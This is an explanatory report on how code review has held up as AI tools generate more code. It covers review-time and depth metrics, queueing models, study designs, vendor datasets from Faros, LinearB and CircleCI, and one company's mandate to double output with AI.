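# Code review under growing volumes of AI-generated code: what the data show

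## What code review is and how its time, depth and failures are measured

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change to a program before it is merged, or accepted into the shared codebase. The usual unit of review is the pull request (PR), a set of code changes submitted together. The practice developed from formal code inspection, which *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes as an intensive procedure with structured meetings and defined roles. In the lighter process that replaced it, an author opens a pull request in an online tool, one or more reviewers read and comment on the changed lines, the author revises, and a reviewer approves or rejects the result.

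Code review serves other purposes besides finding defects. In a Microsoft study described in DX's *what are code reviews even for*, most developers named finding defects as a primary motive for reviewing, but only 14% of review comments were about defects. More than half of the developers used reviews to explore alternative solutions, and many mentioned sharing knowledge or keeping up with their teammates' work. All of this depends on understanding the code, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites earlier research in which reviewers named understanding the change as their main difficulty.

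AI is now used both to write code and to review it. Coding assistants write or suggest code while a developer directs the work. Coding agents carry out a task over many steps and may open the pull request themselves. AI reviewers comment on pull requests. Whether human review has kept up with the extra code depends a good deal on what one measures.

### One pull request from opening to merge

Suppose a developer saves the first piece of work on a change (a commit) at 9:00 on a Monday and opens the pull request at 15:00. An AI reviewer posts a comment within seconds. A colleague first looks at the change on Tuesday at 11:00 and asks for two corrections. The developer makes them, the colleague approves the change on Wednesday at 10:00, and the developer merges it at 16:00.

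| Measure | Starts at | Ends at | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding time | First commit | Opening of the pull request | 6 hours |
| Time to first review | Opening | First human review | 20 hours |
| Review time | First human review | Merge | 29 hours |
| Total cycle time | First commit | Merge | 55 hours |

The division follows He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, who studied the records of one software company. They measure review time from the first human response because bots produced about 38% of the company's review records. If the AI reviewer's comment counted in the example, time to first review would drop from 20 hours to a few seconds and review time would grow from 29 hours to 49, even though everyone had done the same things at the same times.

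Other studies measure review time between different endpoints, and their figures are comparable only if the endpoints match. Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging*, measure from when the author publishes the change and report 20 hours to first response, 43 hours to acceptance and 49 hours to merge. In more than half a million reviews on two older review systems, Gerrit and Phabricator, they found that changes sat idle before the first response and again after approval. Eliminating the idle time after approval could have sped up the Phabricator reviews by 29 to 63%. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (2026) measures "PR latency", the time from submission to closure, whether or not the change is merged.

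It also matters which pull requests enter the calculation. The code-hosting platform GitHub offers companies two review metrics, which GitHub's *Add review cycles and time to adoption phases in the usage API* defines as the median time from creation to first review and the median number of reviews before merge. Both cover merged pull requests only. A pull request that waits three weeks until its author gives up leaves no trace in either. (The names of both fields begin with "avg", but the values are medians.)

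Median review time can also mislead, because a few very slow reviews barely change it. Meta (2022) found a median of a few hours in early 2021, while the slowest quarter of reviews took up to a day longer. Engineers' dissatisfaction was correlated with the time these slow reviews took, so the company targeted the 75th percentile of review time.

### Elapsed time is not reading time

In the example, 49 hours pass between opening and merge, but the colleague may have spent only twenty minutes reading. Nights, meetings, other people's pull requests and the author's own corrections fill the rest. Two published figures give a rough sense of the gap between elapsed time and active work, though they come from different studies and count different things. Kudrjavets and colleagues cite about 24 hours as the typical length of a review at Google, at Microsoft and in open-source projects. *Beyond Code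 Generation* (2026) reports that an average change at Google takes about 60 minutes of active work to get from submission for review to final acceptance.

Meta records both quantities. Its "Time In Review" is the total time a change spends waiting on reviewers, excluding the author's rework. Its "Eyeball Time" is the total time reviewers spend looking at the change. Meta introduced Eyeball Time to guard against rubber-stamping. If reviewers sped up by approving changes without really examining them, Eyeball Time would fall.

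An experiment at Meta shows why it is useful to distinguish time in review from the time reviewers spend looking at code. Authors at Meta can assign a review to a whole team, and then everyone may wait for someone else to act. In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) had the system assign one person at random from the three best-suited candidates. Time in review fell by 11.6% because someone started sooner, and the researchers found no sign that reviewers spent less time looking.

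Most studies of AI-written code have no measure comparable to Eyeball Time. GitHub's public data show when a pull request was opened, commented on, approved and merged, but not how long a reviewer had the page open. If a study using these data finds that review time doubled, reviewers may have spent more time reading, the same time reading after a longer wait, or even less time reading.

### Why waiting can grow much faster than volume

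Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple account of what extra pull requests do to a team. Take a team that can review 10 pull requests a day and receives 8. Assume that they arrive at random moments, that review lengths also vary at random (with an exponential distribution), and that the team handles one at a time. With capacity μ and arrivals λ, the mean time from arrival to the end of review is

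W = 1 / (μ − λ) = 1 / (10 − 8) = 0.5 days.

The review itself takes a tenth of a day on average, so the other 0.4 days are waiting. Now let arrivals rise by 20%, to 9.6 a day:

W = 1 / (10 − 9.6) = 2.5 days.

The total time has grown fivefold, and the waiting time sixfold, from 0.4 to 2.4 days, while each review still takes a tenth of a day. The average number of pull requests in the system, which equals arrivals per day times mean time in days, rises from 4 to 24. Waits are longer because the team has less spare capacity to recover from a busy morning or a difficult change. At 8 arrivals per day, a fifth of its capacity is free, but at 9.6 only one twenty-fifth is. At 10 or more, the queue grows without limit.

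Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula, in which review lengths can follow any distribution:

waiting time = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × mean review length.

Here ρ is the share of capacity in use and c² measures how much review lengths vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). The exponential case has c² = 1, so the formula gives 24 × 1 × 0.1 = 2.4 days for the busy team, as before. The middle factor accounts for variation in review length, which the simple version leaves out. Suppose most AI-drafted changes need only a quick look while a few take a day to review, and c² rises to 3. At the original 8 arrivals a day and the same average review length, waiting would double from 0.4 to 0.8 days.

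*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) supports the general direction, concluding that reviews finish sooner when the queue is short and the change is small. The exact multiples are less certain because a real team has several reviewers with different expertise and can put urgent changes first. More importantly, its capacity isn't fixed. Reviewers with a backlog can shorten the queue by skimming, approving without reading, or leaving a change to an AI reviewer.

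In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, every minute spent on one draft delays all the others when the line is long. The policy that loses the least time is therefore to examine only drafts above a higher threshold of risk, and to examine even those less thoroughly. This is a theoretical result about an ideal reviewer, but it makes steady waiting times ambiguous. If a team's reviewer load (pull requests handled per reviewer in a given period) has doubled while waiting times stayed flat, the team may have become more efficient, or it may be checking less.

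### Four proxies for depth

Most records contain no direct trace of attention, so researchers count things that tend to accompany it.

Review coverage is the share of merged pull requests that received at least one review. Anyone reporting coverage has to say whether AI reviews count, because a project with an AI reviewer on every pull request can reach 100% without any human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* counts a merged pull request as human-reviewed if a human other than the author reviewed it within eight weeks of its creation, and it includes pull requests that authors merged themselves in the denominator. Even this strict rule counts a two-second approval the same as a review that took an afternoon.

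The method of averaging can also change a coverage figure. If one project merges 900 pull requests and reviews half of them, while another merges 100 and reviews 90%, pooled coverage is 54% but the average of the two projects is 70%. In *Comprehension Audits*, the pooled data show a gap in coverage between AI-authored and other pull requests, but the gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors.

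The share of silent approvals reflects the content of reviews more directly. He and colleagues call a human review substantive if it contains a written comment, and silent if it is an approval without one. A rising share of silent approvals may often mean that reviewers are checking less thoroughly, but a reviewer can also read every line of a clean change and have nothing to add, or settle questions with the author in a chat beforehand. The definition can also overstate scrutiny, because an approval with only the comment "looks good" counts as substantive.

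Comments per pull request measure how much discussion a change drew, but the count can include comments from review bots, which wrote about half of all comments in the company that He and colleagues studied. Not all human comments review the code, either. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, sorted human comments on GitHub pull requests and found that more than a quarter of those on agents' pull requests were instructions to AI tools, such as a request to fix a failed check. Their "human review" category still included "lgtm" (looks good to me), "done" and "thanks". A high count is also ambiguous, because it can come from a careful reviewer or from a bad pull request.

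Measuring comments per thousand lines of code adjusts for the size of changes, which matters when AI tools make them longer. *Comprehension Audits* divides human comments on specific lines by all lines added or deleted in the pull requests that humans reviewed. It counts at most 20 comments per reviewer on any one pull request, so that a few long arguments do not dominate. Longer code lowers the rate even if reviewers comment just as much. Two comments on a 200-line change make 10 per thousand lines; if an AI tool solves the same problem in 400 lines and the reviewer makes the same two comments, the rate halves. Some of that drop may reflect less attention to each line, but generated files that nobody would read also count as lines. Because the measure covers only reviewed pull requests, the rate also goes up when a team stops reviewing its least controversial changes, since the changes that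 drew few comments have left the sample.

Each proxy can mislead for different reasons, so agreement among them is stronger evidence than a large change in one. If coverage and comments both fall while silent approvals rise, any explanation other than worse review has to account for all three changes. Reading speed would be more informative than any of these proxies, because experiments have linked it to how many defects reviewers find, but measuring it requires viewing logs, which most studies lack.

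### Defects that get through

A defect escape is a fault that passes review and testing and comes to light after the merge. The number of escapes per change is a product of two quantities:

escapes per change = defects introduced per change × share that checking misses.

The escape rate, the number of defects per change that reach users, can stay flat while review gets worse, because it also depends on how many defects developers introduce. Suppose developers introduce 1.0 defect per change and checking misses 40% of them. The escape rate is 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.4. If AI tools lower the defects introduced to 0.8 but hurried reviewers miss 50%, the rate is still 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Users notice no difference, but the team now depends on the code having fewer defects before review. If the next tool or kind of task brings the defects introduced back to 1.0, the escape rate rises to 0.5.

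Total harm can grow even if the rate of escaped defects per change stays flat. At 0.4 escaped defects per change, 100 merges a month result in 40 escaped defects, and 200 merges result in 80.

The share missed depends on effort. Bartolucci and Vivo model it as

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) e^(−κr),

where r is the time spent on review, p₀ the share missed with no review, p∞ the share that no amount of review would catch, and κ the reviewer's skill. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. Take p₀ = 0.8, p∞ = 0.2 and κ = 2 per hour, values chosen only for illustration. Half an hour of review then leaves 42% of errors undetected, and a quarter of an hour leaves 56%. In their model some of the missed errors later come back to the same team as repair work, which lengthens the queue that caused the hurry.

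No study measures either factor of the product directly, because nobody knows how many defects a change contained. Researchers instead look for signs of later repairs. The most common is the revert, a change that undoes an earlier merged change. Reverts are easy to find, but teams often repair a fault with a new change and leave the old one in place, and they sometimes revert working code for reasons of timing. He and colleagues also describe dilution, in which the number of pull requests grows so quickly that the share that are reverts falls even while the number of reverts increases. They also checked whether authors opened bug fixes in the same repository (the store that holds a project's code) within 7 or 14 days of a merge. Without data on which files changed, they could not tell whether a fix repaired that merge or an older fault. Both measures cover a short period after the merge and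 miss slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

### How studies decide which code AI wrote

An "AI-authored pull request" is one that a study attributes to AI, and studies use different rules to decide this. The evidence comes mainly from four sources.

Tool logs, also called telemetry, are activity records that development tools collect automatically, and they are the most direct evidence of AI use. He and colleagues had monthly logs from two coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code. They counted a developer as an AI user in any month with at least one accepted line from Cursor or any recorded lines or spending in Claude Code. Researchers can use such logs to date adoption well, but they need a company's cooperation to get them. The logs also record use by developer and month, so they don't identify which pull requests contain AI-written code.

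The same company also labelled pull requests "created-by-ai", but the researchers could not observe how the label was applied. The labels and the logs often disagreed. Of the 113 developers who never appeared as AI users in the logs, 36 had authored at least one labelled pull request, and 87 of the 451 logged users had a labelled pull request before their first month of logged AI use.

In public projects, researchers identify AI involvement from account names and other traces. *Comprehension Audits* searches for markers that tools leave in commits, the accounts of known coding agents, and branch names (a branch is a separate line of work) that begin with a tool's name. Branch names vary in reliability. In samples of pull requests flagged only by branch name, the study confirmed AI involvement for 98% of those with the prefix "copilot/" and 42% of those with "claude/"; the rest were indeterminate.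 Missed cases are probably the larger problem. Suggestions accepted inside a code editor leave no mark, some tools add none by default, and squash merging, which combines a pull request's commits into one, can erase existing marks, so the measured share of AI-authored work is a minimum.

The "human" group in such comparisons therefore contains some AI-written code, which tends to make the two groups look more alike than they are. Duma and colleagues found 1,044 pull requests by automated accounts or AI agents in a sample that an existing dataset had labelled human. Studies also need to separate human reviewers from bots. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), which introduced that dataset, does this by username patterns and GitHub's account type, but Duma and colleagues still had to remove hundreds of comments by automated accounts that GitHub listed as ordinary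 users.

Self-reports cover things that logs don't record, such as whether reviewers feel overwhelmed or have stopped reading closely. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large company, and the median respondent reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on review. These answers depend on memory and on who replies, and the survey's response rate was 9%.

### What the study designs can show

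The simplest study design compares measurements before and after a team adopts AI tools. Suppose mean time to first review rises from 10 hours to 16. The comparison shows that the wait grew, but it can't show that AI tools were the cause, because layoffs, a product launch or a new approval rule in the same months could also explain the increase.

Difference-in-differences compares the change among adopters with the change over the same period among those who have not adopted. If time to first review rose by 6 hours in teams that adopted AI tools and by 4 hours, from 10 to 14, in teams without them, the estimated effect of adoption is 6 − 4 = 2 hours. The estimate depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that without AI the adopters would have changed by as much as the others did. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together before adoption, but not whether they would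 have continued to do so. When people adopt at different times, as they did in the company that He and colleagues studied, a staggered version aligns each developer's data to the month they started using AI. If the effect grows over time, early adopters are a poor comparison group for late ones because their work is still changing, so He and colleagues repeated their analysis with methods that exclude such comparisons.

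Difference-in-differences has a more basic problem with review, because adopters and non-adopters share a queue. In the queueing example, suppose half the developers adopt AI and arrivals rise from 8 to 9.6 pull requests a day. Time in the system then rises from 0.5 to 2.5 days for both groups. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 2 − 2 = 0, although adoption caused the entire increase. The method works well for individual outcomes, such as pull requests written per month, but poorly for effects that colleagues share. He and colleagues therefore describe company-wide trends in reviewing without estimating a causal effect.

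A randomised experiment assigns the treatment by chance, so any other differences between the groups, including unmeasured ones, are also due to chance. Rigby and colleagues ran three at Meta, one on 82,000 code changes and the other two on 28,000 and 12,500 authors. The engineers could not tell which version of the reviewer-recommendation system they had, so that knowledge could not have affected their behaviour. The team chose in advance which outcomes it hoped to improve and which it did not want to harm, such as the time reviewers spent looking at changes. However, engineers in different groups can still affect one another through the shared review queue. Meta lists network effects among the difficulties of experimenting on its internal tools, and it built a way to randomise whole clusters of users, which keeps more of the people who affect one another in the same group. Experiments are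 also rare in industry, and results from one company's review system or from short laboratory tasks may not carry over to other settings.

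## Vendor records from thousands of engineering teams

Companies that sell tools for managing software development have activity records from thousands of their customers' teams, and several publish yearly summaries. Many of the most repeated numbers about AI and code review come from these summaries. The publishers have a stake in the results, because each reports a bottleneck that its own product is supposed to relieve. Their samples are paying customers, who may not resemble other teams. Most of the figures are percentage changes without the underlying values, so the best available test is often to compare them with one another.

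### Faros: the same teams at low and high AI adoption

Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (March 2026) analyzes two years of telemetry from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Faros sells a platform that tracks engineering work across a company's tools and enforces policies on that work. Since September 2026, Faros has marketed the platform mainly as a way to manage spending on AI models.

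Faros calculated the percentage change in each measure between each team's two quarters with the lowest use of AI tools and its two quarters with the highest. It published only measures that had data from at least six companies and a statistically significant correlation with AI use. The results mostly concern developers who direct AI tools themselves, because agents working independently opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests.

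| Measure | Change | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Median review time | +441.5% | 5.4 |
| Mean review time | +199.6% | 3.0 |
| Median time to first review | +156.6% | 2.6 |
| Mean pull request size | +51.3% | 1.5 |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% | 1.3 |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% | 1.2 |
| Bugs per developer | +54% | 1.5 |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% | 1.3 |
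| Incidents per month | +57.9% | 1.6 |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% | 3.4 |

The median review time can grow much more than the mean, in percentage terms, when ordinary reviews slow down by a larger factor than the slowest ones. For example, both percentages would be right if the median went from 2 hours to 10.8 and the mean from 20 hours to 60. A huge percentage can therefore come from a small starting value. A fivefold rise is also possible, since 20% more pull requests had that effect on the busy team in the earlier queueing example.

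The 2025 edition covered more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams. Faros reported that review time was up 91%, merged pull requests 98%, pull request size 154% and bugs per developer 9%. Faros warns that only the direction of results is comparable between the two editions, because they cover different teams and periods. Comparing them therefore doesn't establish that the slowdown in review got several times worse within a year. Reading them as a trend would also imply that growth in merged pull requests fell from 98% to 16% and growth in their size from 154% to 51%.

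Faros does not always follow its own advice. It calls the change from +9% to +54% growth in bugs per developer a "concerning acceleration" and attributes the smaller growth in merges to a review bottleneck, but a different set of customers would explain either change equally well. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, went further and presented the two growth rates as levels, describing the defect rate per developer as "up from 9% to 54%".

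### Adoption rose while other things changed

Most teams presumably had their lowest adoption early in the two years and their highest late. That makes the study close to a simple before-and-after comparison, so other changes in that period, such as more thorough logging of incidents, would also affect the result.

The correlation test does not remove this problem. Faros used Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the observations on each of two measures and then compares the rankings. Without ties, the formula is

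ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of observations and d is the difference between an observation's two ranks. Suppose a team's AI use rises in each of eight quarters. Its review time also rises in each, because the company is losing senior staff. Every quarter then has the same rank on both measures, every d is 0, and ρ is 1, the highest possible value. Two random orderings of eight quarters would match this well only once in 40,320 tries, yet in this example AI had no effect on review at all. Faros advertises the report with the words "Correlation, not coincidence". A significance test can indeed make coincidence unlikely, but it leaves every other cause that grew over the same two years in play.

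The rule for publication also biases the report toward measures that changed, because a measure that AI adoption left unchanged would usually fail the significance test and be left out.

A comparison group would help separate the effect of AI from industry-wide trends. By the end of the period, more than half of the developers on 80% of teams used AI tools every week, so few non-adopters remained. Faros could still have compared early adopters with teams that had not yet adopted, as a staggered difference-in-differences study does. Instead, it reports that the deterioration was just as marked in companies with strong engineering practices, which contradicts the surveys by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery. That result is consistent with a harmful effect of AI that good practices cannot prevent, but also with an industry-wide trend that has little to do with AI.

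### What the review figures measure

Faros took its review times from task trackers such as Jira, where each task has a status like "in progress", "in review" or "done". Someone who finishes a review on Thursday but updates the task on Monday adds four days to the recorded time. If AI tools lead developers to keep more tasks open at once, developers may also update each task later, which would increase recorded review time even if reviewing had not changed. Faros does report that developers had 67% more pull requests to handle per day and that 26% more unfinished tasks had gone a week without activity.

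Lead time, measured from when code is first saved to its release, is the only timing measure that does not depend on the trackers. It comes from version control and deployment systems, and it rose by 480%. But only about a tenth of the dataset has this measure, and it varies so much between teams that Faros recommends using only its direction. It therefore gives some independent support for a slowdown somewhere between writing code and releasing it, but little for the size of the increase in review time.

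Comments per pull request rose by 25% and their average length by 22.7%. These increases may not reflect closer human review, because the counts include AI comments and the share of pull requests reviewed by AI agents went from zero to 25% between the two editions. If people still leave four comments per pull request and an AI reviewer adds four more on every fourth one, the average rises from four to five, a 25% increase with no extra human comments. Pull requests also got 51% larger, so comments per changed line fell by roughly 17% (1.25 / 1.513 = 0.83), even with AI comments included.

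The figure for unreviewed merges is even harder to interpret. Faros writes that "31% more PRs are merging without any review", which would naturally describe a count, but elsewhere it describes a higher rate. Suppose a team used to merge 100 pull requests a month, 10 of them without review:

- If the share rose by 31.3%, it went from 10% to 13.1%.
- If the count rose by 31.3%, the team now merges 13.1 unreviewed pull requests. With total merges up 16.2%, the share is 11.3%.

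On the second reading, most of the increase reflects more merging. The share could have fallen if teams' total merges grew faster than merges per developer. Faros reports that completed tasks with a pull request tripled per team, which may reflect this faster growth in total merges, but better linking of tasks to pull requests could also explain the increase.

Neither reading isolates human review, because Faros counts a pull request as reviewed if either a person or an AI agent reviewed it. Since the use of AI reviewers grew quickly at these companies, the share of merges that no person reviewed may have risen more than the share with no review at all. The study therefore makes a decline in human review coverage plausible but doesn't provide a usable estimate of it.

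### The incident figures do not fit together

The most alarming result is that incidents per pull request more than tripled. An incident here is an outage, a security event or another failure that affects users. Faros first described this as a rise in the probability that a merged change causes an incident, but explains in its later summary that the figure is "a ratio, not a probability", because several incidents can be linked to one pull request and not every incident comes from the latest merge.

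There is a larger problem. Incidents per pull request equal incidents divided by pull requests, so two of the published changes imply a third:

change in pull requests = 1.579 / 3.427 = 0.46.

The report's three figures cannot all be right as totals for the same set of teams. If monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%, the number of merged pull requests must have fallen by 54%. But merges per developer rose by 16.2%, so the number of developers would have had to fall by about 60%, and nothing in the report suggests that.

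The bug figures are also roughly consistent with each other. Bugs per developer rose by 54% and merges per developer by 16.2%, which implies that bugs per pull request rose by about 33%. Faros reports 28.7%, which is close enough for averages over slightly different samples.

Two features of Faros's method could explain the discrepancy in the incident figures. A measure needed data from only six companies to be included, so monthly incidents and incidents per pull request may come from different groups of customers. Faros may also have averaged the percentage changes of thousands of teams, though it does not explain how it combined them. Averaging percentages exaggerates increases, especially for rare events. If team A goes from 1 incident per 100 pull requests to 4 (+300%) and team B goes from 4 to 1 (−75%), the average change is +112.5%, even though the two teams together have as many incidents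 as before. Faros excluded outliers, which would reduce this effect but not remove it.

If team sizes stayed constant, the other two figures imply that incidents per pull request rose by about 36% (1.579 / 1.162 = 1.36). This rough estimate has all the weaknesses of its inputs, but it is much closer to the increase in bugs per pull request and a safer reading than a tripling.

Pull requests also got larger, and Faros has not yet adjusted its defect figures for size. Dividing 1.287 by 1.513 gives 0.85, so bugs per changed line may have fallen by about 15%, although users are still affected by the total number of failures. Faros concludes that AI-written code is worse and that companies should improve it before review, but these numbers are also compatible with more code of similar quality arriving in larger pull requests.

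### LinearB: agent-written, AI-assisted and unassisted pull requests

LinearB's *Software Engineering Benchmarks Report ‘26* (2026) compares kinds of pull request rather than following teams over time. LinearB sells dashboards that track developers' productivity, an AI reviewer, and software that routes pull requests to reviewers. The report covers 8.1 million pull requests from about 4,800 teams in 42 countries. Its monthly figures run from January to September 2025, so they describe agents that are now more than a year old.

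LinearB calls a pull request agentic if an AI agent such as Devin or OpenAI's Codex wrote the code and opened the pull request. It calls one AI-assisted if a developer stayed in charge but used AI for a significant part of the code, and unassisted if there was no substantial AI use. LinearB does not explain how it detected AI assistance, which often leaves no trace.

"Pickup time", also called time to first review, is the wait until someone starts reviewing. "Review time" runs from then until merge. LinearB reports both at the 75th percentile, the value that a quarter of cases exceed.

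| Measure | Agent-written | AI-assisted | Unassisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup time, 75th percentile | 1,055 min | 496 min | 201 min |
| Review time, 75th percentile | 382 min | 194 min | 252 min |
| Changed lines, median | 89 | 96 | 26 |
| Changed lines, 75th percentile | 293 | 408 | 157 |
| Merged within 30 days | 32.7% | not given | 84.4% |

Agent-written pull requests waited about five times as long for a reviewer as unassisted ones, and AI-assisted ones waited about two and a half times as long. Once review began, it took 52% longer for agent-written pull requests than for unassisted ones, but 23% less time for AI-assisted ones, even though AI-assisted pull requests were the largest of the three kinds.

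Accounts of the report often miss this distinction. Pearson (2026), writing for LinearB itself in *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down*, states that AI-generated pull requests wait more than 16 hours "on average" and then move through review faster, in 194 minutes against 252. The 16-hour figure is the 75th percentile for agent-written pull requests, while the 194-minute figure is for AI-assisted ones. No group in the data has both the long wait and the quick review. The title of baeseokjae's *LinearB 2026 Engineering Benchmarks* applies the fivefold multiple to review, but the multiple is for pickup. A podcast description in Brapodd's *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* attributes the low merge rate to AI-assisted work, although LinearB measured it for agent-written pull requests. Accounts differ on whether AI makes review five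 times slower, 50% slower, or faster.

LinearB suggests that reviewers skim AI-assisted code, which would explain why they review large changes quickly, but its records of elapsed time can't confirm this. Reviewers could be just as careful and still finish sooner because the author of an AI-assisted change is a colleague who can answer questions and press for a decision. These changes also add new code more often than they modify existing code, and new code may be easier to review.

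The long wait for agent-written code also has several possible causes. LinearB notes that companies often give agents small, low-priority tasks and that nobody may feel responsible for getting the results merged. The published figures do not compare pull requests of the same size and urgency within the same team, as a fair test would. The acceptance rates have the same problem. A rate of 32.7% may partly reflect reviewers rejecting bad code, but it also includes pull requests that everybody ignored. Trends in acceptance also differed by tool, with Devin's rate rising towards the human level from April 2025 and the rate for GitHub's Copilot beginning to decline in May.

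The review times also cover only merged pull requests, which make up a third of agent-written pull requests and five-sixths of human ones. They leave out time spent on changes that reviewers eventually rejected, which may be a large part of the work of reviewing agent-written code.

The ratios between the AI-use groups may still hold, but 201 minutes is not a reliable guide to how long an ordinary team's pull requests wait. In LinearB's general benchmarks, an organisation in the middle of the ranking has a 75th-percentile review time of 15 to 24 hours, while all three groups in the comparison by AI use are between 3.2 and 6.4 hours. A few very active organisations with fast reviews could dominate the comparison by AI use, or it may use a subset of the data. LinearB does not report how many pull requests each group contains, so it is impossible to tell.

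### CircleCI: more activity before merging than after

CircleCI runs automated builds and tests for software teams and also sells tools for checking AI-written code. Its records cover what happens before and after review. A "workflow" is a sequence of automated checks, usually triggered when someone saves new code to the shared system. Code on a feature branch is separate work until it joins the shared codebase on the main branch.

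CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) analysed 28.7 million workflows from September 2025. The average number of runs per day was 59% higher than a year earlier, but the median project gained only 4%, so a small number of very active customers produced most of the growth. For the median team, runs on feature branches rose by 15.2% while runs on the main branch fell by 6.8%. Only the top 5% of teams clearly increased activity on both, by 85% on feature branches and 26% on the main branch.

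CircleCI interprets this as AI-written code piling up before it can be merged. This interpretation is reasonable and matches the longer waits that Faros and LinearB report. However, CircleCI has no data on reviews, and its comparison covers all customers, whether or not they used AI. The number of runs is also a poor proxy for the number of pull requests, because a team may test one change many times before merging it. If coding agents run the tests after every small revision, feature-branch activity grows even without a backlog. And if pull requests are 50% larger, as in the Faros data, a team can merge more code in fewer merges. Bowley argues in *More code, less delivery* that only main-branch runs should count as throughput, since work on a feature branch is unfinished.

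The success rate of main-branch runs fell to 70.8% in September 2025, the lowest in more than five years. Code normally reaches the main branch after review, so the drop could mean that reviewers are missing more faults. But automated checks caught these failures, so they are not defect escapes in the strict sense, and some come from unreliable tests or a broken build system.

The success rate then recovered to 76.7% in CircleCI's *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026), which uses data from March 2026. Feature-branch runs were 7.7% higher than a year before, and main-branch runs were flat instead of falling. The two reports use slightly different rules for including workflows, which may explain part of the recovery. Still, AI use was spreading throughout this period, so if more AI-written code simply meant more broken builds, the success rate should have fallen further.

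### Vendor records analysed by outside economists

The Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who have no product to sell, also used vendor records in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper updated in November 2026. According to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), their data come from Jellyfish, another company that sells engineering analytics, and contain 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026. They include records of which firms adopted which AI tools.

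*SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents* (Cross, 2026) reports that review time rose by 49% at firms using coding agents, while code volume rose by up to 30%. Faros also found that review time rose, but its increase was about four times as large for the mean and nine times as large for the median. The two studies differ in their customers, periods and definitions, so the gap does not show that either miscalculated, but it is a reason not to treat Faros's fivefold figure as typical of companies that adopt AI.

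The vendors' results are closer together on pull request size. DX, which also analyses engineering data for companies, found that the median pull request had grown by 64%, while the Faros study found that the mean had grown by 51%. Size is measured directly from the code, so it doesn't depend on when someone updates a task or when a review is considered to have started.

Along with the extra time reviewers spent, the Harvard data show that formal requests for changes nearly doubled from a baseline of 13%. The code may have been worse, or the reviewers stricter, but if reviewers had generally drifted towards approving everything, that figure would have fallen.

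## One company's attempt to double output with AI

Records from hundreds of firms can show that review slowed, but little about how any one company dealt with the backlog. A study by He and colleagues followed a single company, a mid-sized business-software firm, through the whole process. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed the several hundred research and development staff, telling them to double engineering productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. The goal, which later became public, would be measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month.

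The company gave the researchers its pull request history and its logs of AI use, but took no part in the analysis or the writing. The data run from January 2024 to April 2026 and cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, excluding those opened by bots. The researchers picked the company because it was close to a best case: young, keen on AI and willing to pay for it without a cap. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's "created-by-ai" label.

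Output doubled, from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026 (2.09 times as many).

### How the study isolates the effect of AI tools

The raw doubling includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company in those months. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues used staggered difference-in-differences on the 564 developers with at least three active months (451 AI users and 113 non-users).

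Comparing each developer with their own earlier output matters because the early adopters were far more productive than their colleagues before they had the tools. The model uses logarithms, so it compares growth factors instead of differences. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, while colleagues without AI go from 10 to 12. The developer's output grew by a factor of 1.5 and the colleagues' by 1.2, so the estimated effect is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25.

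Aligning the data to each developer's starting month also helps to separate the effect of adoption from that of the mandate. Everyone received the email at once, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that happened at the company from June 2025 onwards. Developers adopted AI at different times over many months, so a jump in output that follows each person's own starting date is harder to explain by a common cause. Before adoption, the output of future users and of other developers moved roughly in parallel, as the method requires.

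### Why the authors prefer 1.46 to 2.09

The study splits the gain into a jump when a developer starts using AI and further growth as that developer accumulates AI-written code. In simplified form, the preferred model is

log(monthly pull requests) = developer's usual level + effect of the calendar month + 0.11 × (uses AI) + 0.025 × log(1 + AI-written lines so far).

At the level of use that developers had reached by April 2026, the two AI terms add up to 0.38, and e^0.38 = 1.46. The calendar-month term accounts for anything that affected everyone's output in a given month, such as a holiday, a deadline or general pressure from the target. A looser version, which replaces the monthly terms with a single before-and-after term for the mandate, gives 1.72. The authors prefer 1.46 because it excludes increases that users and non-users shared.

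The estimate does not account for a factor of roughly 2.09 / 1.46 = 1.4. This division is approximate because the raw figure compares averages over somewhat different groups of people. Some of the remainder may be due to AI, since about a third of the supposed non-users had written pull requests that carried the AI label.

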